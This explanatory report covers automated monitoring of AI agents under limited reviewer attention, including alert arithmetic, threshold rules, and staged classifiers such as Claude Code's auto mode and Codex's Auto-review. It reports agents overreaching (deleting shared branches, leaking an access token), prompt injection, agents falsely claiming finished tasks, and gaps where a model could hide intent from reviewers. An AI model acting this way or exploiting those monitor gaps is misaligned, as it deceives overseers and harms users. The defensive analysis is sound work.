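# Automated monitoring of AI outputs and agent actions when human reviewers have limited attention

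## What AI monitors watch and when a person is asked

An AI monitor is an automated system that scores the risk of what another AI system writes or does. Some monitors apply fixed rules, some are classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), and others are language models that assess each case against written instructions. When a score exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alert. Software handles many alerts on its own and escalates the rest, meaning it sends them to a person for a decision.

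Companies run monitors because nobody can read everything a widely used AI system produces. Monitors make mistakes, so a person has to sort the real alerts from the false ones. How well that person does this depends heavily on how many alerts arrive.

### Outputs and actions

Output monitors check text, code and answers. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of the "constitutional classifiers" that the AI company Anthropic runs to catch policy violations in its models' outputs in real time. A wrong answer usually causes harm when somebody believes it or acts on it, so the harm still depends on how a person responds.

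An agent, a language model that pursues a goal by using software tools, may act with no person present. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a request. A trajectory is the full record of a session (instructions, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning). Action monitors score tool calls, and they matter more as agents gain more power to act. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

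Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. Agents deleted shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Agents can also make honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection), and a model might pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its monitor mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes, because its internal testing had produced examples of both.

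### Before the action and after it

A check before an action runs can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait and can't use the action's result. A check after execution can use the result and the rest of the trajectory, but by then it can only limit the damage. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

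A check that runs before an action may still be unable to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains free to run, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next.

Later checks depend on good logs, which cost money. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. In this case, storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical, and several companies hold the records and do not share them.

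Operators can also run an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and which networks it can reach. This can greatly reduce the number of actions that need checking. Some people argue that such limits should replace monitoring, but Srikumar and Nguyen fairly object that limits only work against failures somebody predicted.

### One command through the pipeline

In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them.

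Before any model assesses the command, Anthropic applies any rule the user or the organisation has written that denies such a command or always requires asking a person. Other rules let harmless actions through without further checks. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, where the developer can review the changes later. Deleting branches on a shared server is not exempt, so the command goes to a classifier, a separate language model.

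Many monitors return a number, and the operator picks the threshold. Anthropic's classifier returns a yes or a no, so the wording of its instructions sets the threshold. At the first pass, those instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. It would block the deletion here because the request was vague, the action is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

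Claude Code can block an agent's action without involving a person. It sends the agent the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the process instead.

Four things can happen to the command. It can run, or the monitor can block it and leave the agent to try something else. The system can also show the user an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse this one action before it runs. Or the system can queue the case for a specialist, usually after the command has run, since few developers will wait hours for a security team.

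*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A separate reviewing agent, Auto-review, assessed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer approach after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. The ratios vary with the kind of work and the sandbox settings.

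OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate from the working agent because training pushes the working agent to finish the task, which can make an approval boundary one more obstacle to overcome. A reviewer that only judges the request is also easier to test and improve. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer could still miss a model hiding its intentions, which could write an innocent-looking request or do its harm among the actions inside the sandbox that Auto-review never assesses.

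### The user and the analyst

The people who answer alerts do one of two quite different jobs.

A user answers approval prompts in the middle of other work, and approving lets the waiting agent continue. The user knows best what they asked for but may not understand what the command does. Refusing delays their work immediately, while a wrong approval may harm someone else. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster. That job could have belonged to a colleague.

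Developers face many approval prompts, and answering them is nobody's main task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number at dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day, and users approve 97% of the prompts. They can also avoid the prompts by switching them off or by writing rules that approve whole classes of command in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that covers nearly anything a program can do.

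An analyst on a security or safety team reviews a queue of alerts from many people's sessions. The analyst's job is to find problems, and they usually have no unfinished task of their own that depends on a quick approval. But they did not write the original request, so they have to reconstruct it. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own security team does this. When software on a computer reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI triage agent collects the user's request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any network blocks, and passes its analysis to the team. The analysts then decide whether the activity was expected, was a harmless mistake or needs to be escalated.

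Because of these differences, the fix for a bad alert depends on who receives it. Users need fewer interruptions and a plain explanation of what the command will do, while analysts need the context that users already have.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

A monitor's decision has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a dangerous case that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a dangerous case that it misses. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless case that it lets pass. The table uses invented counts for one day's tool calls at one company.

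| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless | 100 (false positives) | 9,880 (true negatives) | 9,980 |
| Total | 116 | 9,884 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate, which some developers call the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, 100 of 9,980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, 16 of 116, or about 14%.

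People often confuse the last two figures. This monitor wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless cases, but the analyst sees only the alerts, and roughly six in seven of those are false alarms.

If each alert takes ten minutes to examine properly, the day's 116 alerts need more than 19 hours. One analyst with six hours for review can examine 36. That is the company's alert budget, the number of alerts its reviewers can examine properly in a given time. The other 80 wait, or somebody closes them after a glance. As alerts accumulate, most of them false, reviewers become less attentive and less accurate, which is called alert fatigue.

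The number of alerts and the number of human decisions can differ widely. When Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks a harmless command, the agent usually just has to retry once, and no person is notified. The alert budget applies only to alerts that aren't handled automatically.

### Why people stay in the process

The main practical reason to ask a person is that whether an action is dangerous often depends on what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified the risky action but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Asking the user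 settles whether they consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Other judgements need specialist knowledge. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that if a monitor flags a possible compliance violation at the bank, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory, and skill at sorting alerts is not enough for that.

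Accountability is another reason to ask a person, because when a decision harms someone, an organisation needs a person who had the power to stop it and can answer for letting it through. Jarmak's rule is to assign responsibility only where control exists. By that rule, a reviewer who has eight seconds per case and cannot halt the system should not be held responsible, whatever their job title.

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers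 to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

Article 14's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest. It sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle, so a person who understands the bias may still have 116 alerts to clear by the end of a shift. The European Commission's *Article 26* text comes a little closer to addressing this workload problem. It requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

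These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, because technical standards and national authorities were late. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, would probably fall outside both groups.

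### Attention as the limit

When agents make twice as many tool calls, a monitor has to produce twice as many scores, and a company can buy the computing power for that. Competent human attention is much harder to buy. Jarmak notes that review capacity in large software organisations was scarce even before agents began proposing changes. Cybersecurity has had the same shortage for years. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and miss critical ones. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

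Better filtering slows the growth in human review work but doesn't stop it. At the ratio in OpenAI's snapshot, a million agent actions would produce 300 questions for users, and a hundred million would produce 30,000, not counting alerts in the security team's queue.

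## Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms, and how to set a threshold

When dangerous cases are rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is good. This follows from simple arithmetic, which an operator can also use to work out how low the false positive rate has to be.

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N cases, πN are dangerous, and the monitor flags rπN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are harmless, and the monitor flags f(1 − π)N of those by mistake. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

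precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Recall can't exceed 1, so πr can't exceed the base rate. If dangerous cases are rare and f is larger than the base rate, most alerts will be false even with perfect recall.

### A million tool calls a day

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and 100 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 0.01%. The company's monitor has a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. Anthropic published those two rates for Claude Code's classifier, which the next section examines. The other numbers are invented.

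The monitor flags 83 of the dangerous calls. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000, so its precision is about 2% (83 in 4,083). If an analyst needs three minutes per alert, a single day's alerts take about 204 hours to review. The company would need 34 analysts, each reviewing alerts for six hours a day.

Better recall would barely help, because a monitor that caught all 100 dangerous calls would still have a precision of only 2.4%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more, as the table shows with recall held at 83%.

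| False positive rate | False alerts per day | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% | 504 hours |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 2.0% | 204 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.7% | 54 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 45% | 9 hours |

The company can also start from the number of alerts its reviewers can check. Suppose that is 200 a day, which takes ten hours. At 83% recall, 83 of the 200 would be true alerts, leaving room for 117 false ones. The false positive rate would have to be at most 117 in 999,900, or about 0.012%, which is 1/34 of the monitor's actual rate. Recall would probably also fall below 83%, because a threshold high enough to remove that many false alerts usually removes some true ones too.

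In practice nobody knows the base rate exactly, and the number of alerts is a poor guide to it. With 1,000 dangerous calls a day instead of 100, the monitor would raise about 4,800 alerts, with a precision of 17%. With only 10, it would raise about 4,000, with a precision of 0.2%. Reviewers would struggle to tell these cases apart until they had worked through a good part of the queue.

### Axelsson and intrusion detection

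The argument comes from computer security, where *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to software that watches a network for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging how likely something is from a test result alone, ignoring how rare it is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

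The longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small office network whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two break-ins a day leave about ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2%, close to the figure for the million tool calls.

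Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Detectors that looked for known attack patterns came closer, but it was unclear how well those results would carry over to live networks.

Low precision is a problem even when the number of alarms is manageable. Axelsson believed that a security officer with time to check every alarm would soon learn to ignore them if most were false. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on research into the control rooms of power stations, mills and ships. A later section covers newer evidence on reviewers.

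He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while break-ins would not increase as fast. The same could happen with agents. If a company doubles its agents' routine work and the number of dangerous calls stays the same, the base rate halves and precision roughly halves.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later study of the same problem, points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

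### From single calls to whole sessions

The 0.4% false positive rate in the example applies to each tool call, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in a session. A harmless call has a 99.6% chance of passing. If a false positive on one call doesn't change the chance of a false positive on another, the chance that 200 harmless calls all pass is 0.996^200, or about 45%. About 55% of harmless sessions of that length therefore contain at least one false positive.

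A monitor's errors are often correlated. The calls in a session share a user, a project and a set of tools, so whatever causes one error is likely to cause another. A harmless script with an alarming name could trigger an alert every time it runs.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits on the share of harmless sessions with a false positive when it is unknown how errors depend on each other. If each session has 200 calls and each call has a 0.4% chance of a false positive, that share could be anywhere from 0.4%, if all the errors fall in the same few sessions, to 80%, if no session has more than one.

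Sessions average 0.8 false positives in either case, so analysts who review single calls have the same amount of work. Clustering saves time for analysts who review whole sessions, because they can dismiss many alerts together.

False alarms are much worse for the affected users when they cluster. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly denied, a harmless session of 200 calls would reach Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row about once in 79,000 sessions. But a developer whose project repeatedly triggers false alarms could reach it every day.

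Gao found some clustering of false alarms in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts while facing prompt injection attacks. One monitor that used only visible text had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on the Slack tasks. It raised only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

An operator should therefore measure the false positive rate in the unit that takes up someone's time. That is the call if every flagged call interrupts a user, or the session if an analyst opens the whole trajectory.

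### Three rules for choosing the threshold

Three rules for setting a threshold are in common use, and they need different information.

The cost rule compares the price of the two possible mistakes. Call the cost of a false alert C_false and the cost of a missed dangerous case C_miss. If a case has probability p of being dangerous, leaving it alone costs p × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when:

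p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This applies the principle in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) of making the prediction with the lowest expected cost. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. That is the base rate in the example, so the company should then flag even a call that looks no more suspicious than average.

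The cost rule works only if the monitor's scores are real probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the calls it scores at 2% are dangerous. Developers often build monitors on test sets in which half the cases are dangerous, which makes the scores far too high for live traffic. A call that would correctly score 50% in the test set has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous in the company's stream.

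The rule also assumes that every false alert imposes the same burden and that reviewers catch every dangerous case that reaches them. Alert fatigue makes both assumptions false, as a later section explains.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied penalties of this kind to 125 actions by coding agents. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action from 0 to 100. The penalty was 1 for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person.

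But Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by the study's labels. When two-thirds of actions are dangerous and misses are much worse than false alarms, it makes sense to escalate nearly everything. In ordinary traffic, the same weighting of misses against false alarms would probably let most actions run. Turan also acknowledges that a less extreme weighting would change the result.

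Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, the operator caps the false positive rate and picks the threshold that gives the highest recall within that cap. The operator needs a sample of harmless cases to find this threshold, but doesn't need to know the base rate or decide how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

If you choose the threshold at which the false positive rate in the sample equals the cap, the true rate may still be above the cap, because a sample is about as likely to make the monitor look too good as too bad. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets with a cap of 5%, and the true rate was above the cap in about half of them.

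Their remedy is to leave a safety margin. They sort the scores of harmless cases not used to train the monitor and set the threshold at one of the higher scores. They pick the rank of that score so that the chance of exceeding the cap is at most a chosen value, such as 5%. This limit assumes that the harmless cases are independent and come from the same population as future ones. The method does not guarantee any level of recall, which may be close to zero at that threshold.

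The budget rule is the simplest way to set a threshold. The operator ranks each day's cases by score and sends the top k to reviewers, where k is the alert budget. The scores don't have to be probabilities, as long as dangerous cases tend to rank near the top.

This rule fixes only the reviewers' workload. On a quiet day they still get 200 alerts, which may all be harmless. If an attacker causes 500 dangerous calls in a day, reviewers see at most 200 of them. The rule also can't be used to block calls before they run, because the day's ranking isn't complete until the day is over. A live system has to use a threshold from earlier days, so the number of alerts will vary.

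How much a larger review budget improves recall depends on the monitor. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection for agents that spend money. One detection system had a recall of 26% at a review budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. Going from 5% to 10% would have doubled the reviewers' work without improving recall. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the review budget.

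Coarse scores can keep the budget rule and the Neyman–Pearson rule from working. If a monitor scores calls in whole numbers from 1 to 10 and 3,000 calls get a 10, no threshold will produce 200 alerts, and the operator has to pick 200 of the 3,000 some other way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10 but averages several samples from the monitor, which gives finer steps.

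If the company's traffic triples and the mix of calls doesn't change, the threshold stays the same under both the cost rule and the Neyman–Pearson rule, so alerts triple. Under the budget rule, the threshold rises to keep alerts at 200, so recall falls.

The budget rule therefore suits an analyst queue, where the number of working hours is fixed. The Neyman–Pearson rule suits automatic blocking, where every false positive disrupts someone's work and nobody has to read the alerts. The cost rule is still useful for checking the budget. If the lowest-ranked case reviewers see is well above the cost threshold, the cases ranked just below it probably deserve review too, and the company should hire more reviewers or get a better monitor.

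### Accuracy and the area under the curve

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, is almost useless here. The monitor in the million-call example is 99.6% accurate, but a monitor that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 100 dangerous calls.

Benchmarks overstate a monitor's precision when dangerous cases are more common in the test set than in real use. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, the monitor with 83% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate would have a precision of 99.5%, compared with 2% in the company's stream. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, is inflated in the same way.

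For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate below 10% instead of F1. This is a better measure, but a 10% limit is very loose for a large deployment, since it would allow up to 100,000 false alerts across a million harmless calls. This comparison is rough because their benchmark counts whole conversations instead of single calls.

Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (ties count as half). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The area does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors.

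The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a company with a small alert budget can only use rates below a fraction of a percent. A monitor could score every dangerous call above 99% of harmless calls but below the remaining 1%. Its area would be 0.99, which looks excellent. But in a stream of a million calls, about 10,000 harmless calls would rank above every dangerous one, and a team that reviewed the top 200 would find no dangerous calls.

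Gao found a real case that comes close to this with probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). One probe had an area of 0.92 on AgentDojo, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions.

Part of that gap arises because the area applied to single attempts and the threshold to cases with up to ten attempts each. But a milder form of the pattern also appeared on two other data sets. There, monitors that combined probes with text features had areas of 0.96 and 0.93, and at the 5% setting they caught 64% and 72% of positive cases. This was clearly better than text features alone, though well below what the areas might suggest.

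A monitor's area and its performance at a given false positive rate can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a monitor to do well only at false positive rates up to 10%. Its area fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The monitor with the largest area may therefore not be the best one at the threshold in use. The training method isn't a reliable fix, because a version aimed at 5% did worse than the original.

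### How many harmless examples a low rate needs

A company that wants a false positive rate below 0.01% needs a lot of evidence that it has one. Suppose the true rate is f. The monitor then gets through n independent harmless cases without a false positive with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives:

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − f)

For small f, the required number of cases is close to 3/f, which statisticians call the rule of three. At f = 0.01%, it is 29,956. If a monitor makes no false positives on that many independent harmless cases, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%. Tong and colleagues derive the same formula for the smallest sample with which their method can work.

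Even a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.005%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires 30,000 cases without a false positive. If one false positive occurs, the company needs about 47,000 cases in total to make the same claim.

Reviewers only need to check the few of the 30,000 calls that the monitor flags, because an unflagged call can't be a false positive.

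A bigger obstacle is that the calls may not be independent. If the 30,000 calls come from 150 sessions of 200 calls each, and errors cluster within sessions, the sample may provide little more information than 150 independent cases. If none of the 150 sessions contains a false positive, the rule of three only supports claiming that fewer than 2% of harmless sessions contain one.

Many evaluations are far too small to support claims about low rates. One component of the system in *Agentic Commerce Bench* had no false positives in 80 legitimate cases, and the paper properly reports the rate as "at most 3.8%" rather than zero. In the million-call stream, a rate of 3.8% would produce about 38,000 false alerts a day.

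Gao had an even smaller sample in a test with web-browsing agents. It contained only 23 independent groups of harmless cases, and certifying a false positive rate of 10% requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no usable threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

Conformal statistical methods are another way to set a threshold from a limited sample. The operator collects scores from n harmless cases and uses one of the highest as the threshold, choosing its rank based only on n and the target false-alarm rate. A new harmless case will then exceed the threshold with probability no greater than the target.

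This works with any score, even one that isn't a probability. It also works with the highest score in each session. The guarantee then covers the whole session, and the calls within it don't have to be independent.

For a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the basic conformal method needs only 9,999 harmless cases, while the rule of three needs 30,000. The conformal method needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over all possible samples, so a threshold set from one unlucky sample can produce a false-alarm rate above the target. The rule of three gives the company 95% confidence that the particular threshold it uses will meet the target.

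Both approaches assume that future harmless cases will resemble the sample. When they don't, false alarms can exceed the target rate. In Gao's AgentDojo results, thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. Gao calculated that, for the monitor at 18.7%, a rate at least that high would have only about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same population. New tools, new kinds of work and changes to the monitored model can all make future cases differ from the sample. A later section covers how model updates affect scores.

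A threshold can also meet its false alarm target and be useless because it never triggers an alert. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that warn of failure while an agent is still working, with conformal thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate. In 25 of 48 test runs, the monitor raised no alerts. Its scores were too coarse, and successful sessions reached the highest risk level so often that no permitted threshold could flag it. The monitor did best on customer-service tasks, where one configuration caught 84% of failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%. Another configuration on the same tasks slightly exceeded the target, with a false alarm rate of 11.2%.

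### Finding false success on a fixed budget

An agent sometimes reports that it has finished a task when it has not. For example, it may tell an airline customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and compares two kinds of monitor for finding it under the budget rule.

The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions from eight families of language models. A program checked the final state of the database, so the result didn't depend on what the agent claimed. The agents failed in 1,730 sessions. Advani used the wording of the closing message to separate failures that the agent admitted from false successes, where the agent claimed success ("has been processed"), and counted 616 false successes. Human labels for 200 of the failed sessions matched these labels 91.5%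 of the time.

One monitor was a small classifier that Advani trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs. The others were language models that read the session and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani tried five models with several prompts. The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed.

The table gives the results when each monitor flags a fixed share of sessions for review.

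| Share flagged | Trained detector: recall | Trained detector: precision | Best judge: recall | Best judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The detector also took about a millisecond per session, compared with about four seconds for the judge. Advani concludes that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review.

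That comparison is unfair to the judge. Recall times the base rate equals precision times the share flagged, so we can calculate each test's base rate from the table. It was about 7% for the detector and about 45% for the judge, whose test set contained similar numbers of false and true successes. When 45% of sessions are false successes and a monitor may flag only 10% of all sessions, even a perfect monitor can't catch more than about 22% of the false successes, so the judge's 13% should be compared with 22% rather than 100%.

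The detector is probably better than the judge, but by less than the recall figures suggest. Flagging 10% of sessions at random would find about 10% of false successes, so the judge did only slightly better than chance. The area under the curve, which is unaffected by the difference in base rates, was at most 0.64 for the judges and about 0.83 for the detector on tasks it had not seen in training.

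Advani argues that judges take confident language as evidence of success, and that agents use it whether or not they succeeded. All five judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The detector learned from the same words in the closing message that were used to label its data, so it could have been rediscovering the labelling rule. Advani tested for this by training it without the closing message, and its performance barely changed. A second experiment avoided the overlap by taking labels from a database status field and showing the detector only the sequence of calls the agents made. The detector's area under the curve was 0.95 in that experiment, compared with at most 0.54 for the judges.

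When Advani trained the detector on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the area fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the classifier. For the simplest classifier, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting raised the area to about 0.8.

The 50% precision also depends on how common false success was in the test. At the 10% setting, the detector's false positive rate works out to roughly 5%. If only 1% of a company's sessions ended in false success, the same threshold would give about 12% precision. The test also left out sessions in which the agent admitted failure or ended with an ambiguous message, and a live queue would include both.

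## Cheap filters followed by careful checks

In the million-call example, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.4% still raised about 4,000 false alerts a day. Achieving even that rate usually requires a careful check by a capable model, and running one on every tool call is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore use a staged monitor, which runs a cheap check on every case and a careful check only on the cases the cheap one flags.

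For agents, the first step is usually a set of fixed rules. An allowlist, which takes almost no compute to apply, lets through kinds of action the developer considers safe, such as reading a file. A fast filter then checks everything else. The developer tunes it for recall, so it flags nearly all the dangerous cases along with many harmless ones. Finally, a slower model, which often reasons in writing before it answers, re-examines the flagged cases and clears most of them.

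### How the stages combine

Let f₁ be the first stage's false positive rate, and let k be the share of those false positives that the second stage keeps. The false positive rate of the whole pipeline is:

f = f₁ × k

If the first stage flags 10% of harmless cases and the second keeps 5% of those, the pipeline flags 0.5%. Recall multiplies in the same way. If r₁ is the first stage's recall and q is the share of its true positives that the second stage keeps, then:

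r = r₁ × q

A first stage that catches 95% of dangerous cases and a second that keeps 90% of those catch 85.5% between them.

Neither k nor q can exceed 1, so a later stage can remove alerts but can't recover a case that an earlier stage let through. If an allowlist exempts a dangerous action, the pipeline misses it, however good the later models are. A human reviewer is also a stage, so if a monitor with 83% recall sends its alerts to a reviewer who recognises 80% of the true ones, the two together catch 66%.

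Developers have to measure k and q on the cases that the first stage flags, which tend to be harder than average. Suppose two monitors each have a false positive rate of 5% when tested alone. Their combined rate would be 0.25% if their errors were independent, but 5% if they erred on the same cases.

The average cost per case is c₁ + s × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks and s is the share of cases that the first check flags. If the second check costs ten times as much as the first and the first flags 8.5% of cases, the average is 1.85 times the cost of the first check. Running only the second check on every case would cost ten times as much as the first check.

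Under the cost rule from the previous section, the first stage can have such a low threshold because a false positive there triggers one more automated check instead of taking several minutes of a person's time. Suppose a miss costs $1,000, a human review $3 and a second automated check one cent. Sending a case straight to a person is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. Sending it to the second automated check is worthwhile above about 0.001%, or slightly more because that check also misses some dangerous cases.

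### Auto mode's tiers and stages

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first covers reads, searches and anything the user's own rules allow, and the second covers edits inside the project folder. These are the exempt calls described earlier. The classifier checks all other calls, which make up the third tier and include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, edits outside the project folder and launching further agents.

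A user's rules could defeat this arrangement by exempting the riskiest commands, so in auto mode Claude Code suspends any rule it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that allow nearly as much.

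In the March version, both stages of the classifier used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first stage, the model is instructed to err towards blocking and answers yes or no in a single token (a word or piece of a word). If the answer is yes, the model reads the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. The first stage uses little compute because the model writes almost nothing. The second uses less than it otherwise would because the system can reuse most of the processing from the first.

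In both stages, the model compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, checks for exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. The rules cover irreversible deletion, sending data outside the organisation, weakening security, running untrusted code and bypassing review. One exception lets the agent install software packages that the project already lists.

Auto mode also scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them. This scan adds a warning to suspicious text but doesn't block anything, so it is separate from the two stages.

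Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages | What the second stage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% false positive rate | 0.4% false positive rate | 4.7% of the false positives |
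| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% miss rate | 17% miss rate | 89% of the true positives |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% miss rate | 5.7% miss rate | 96% of the true positives |

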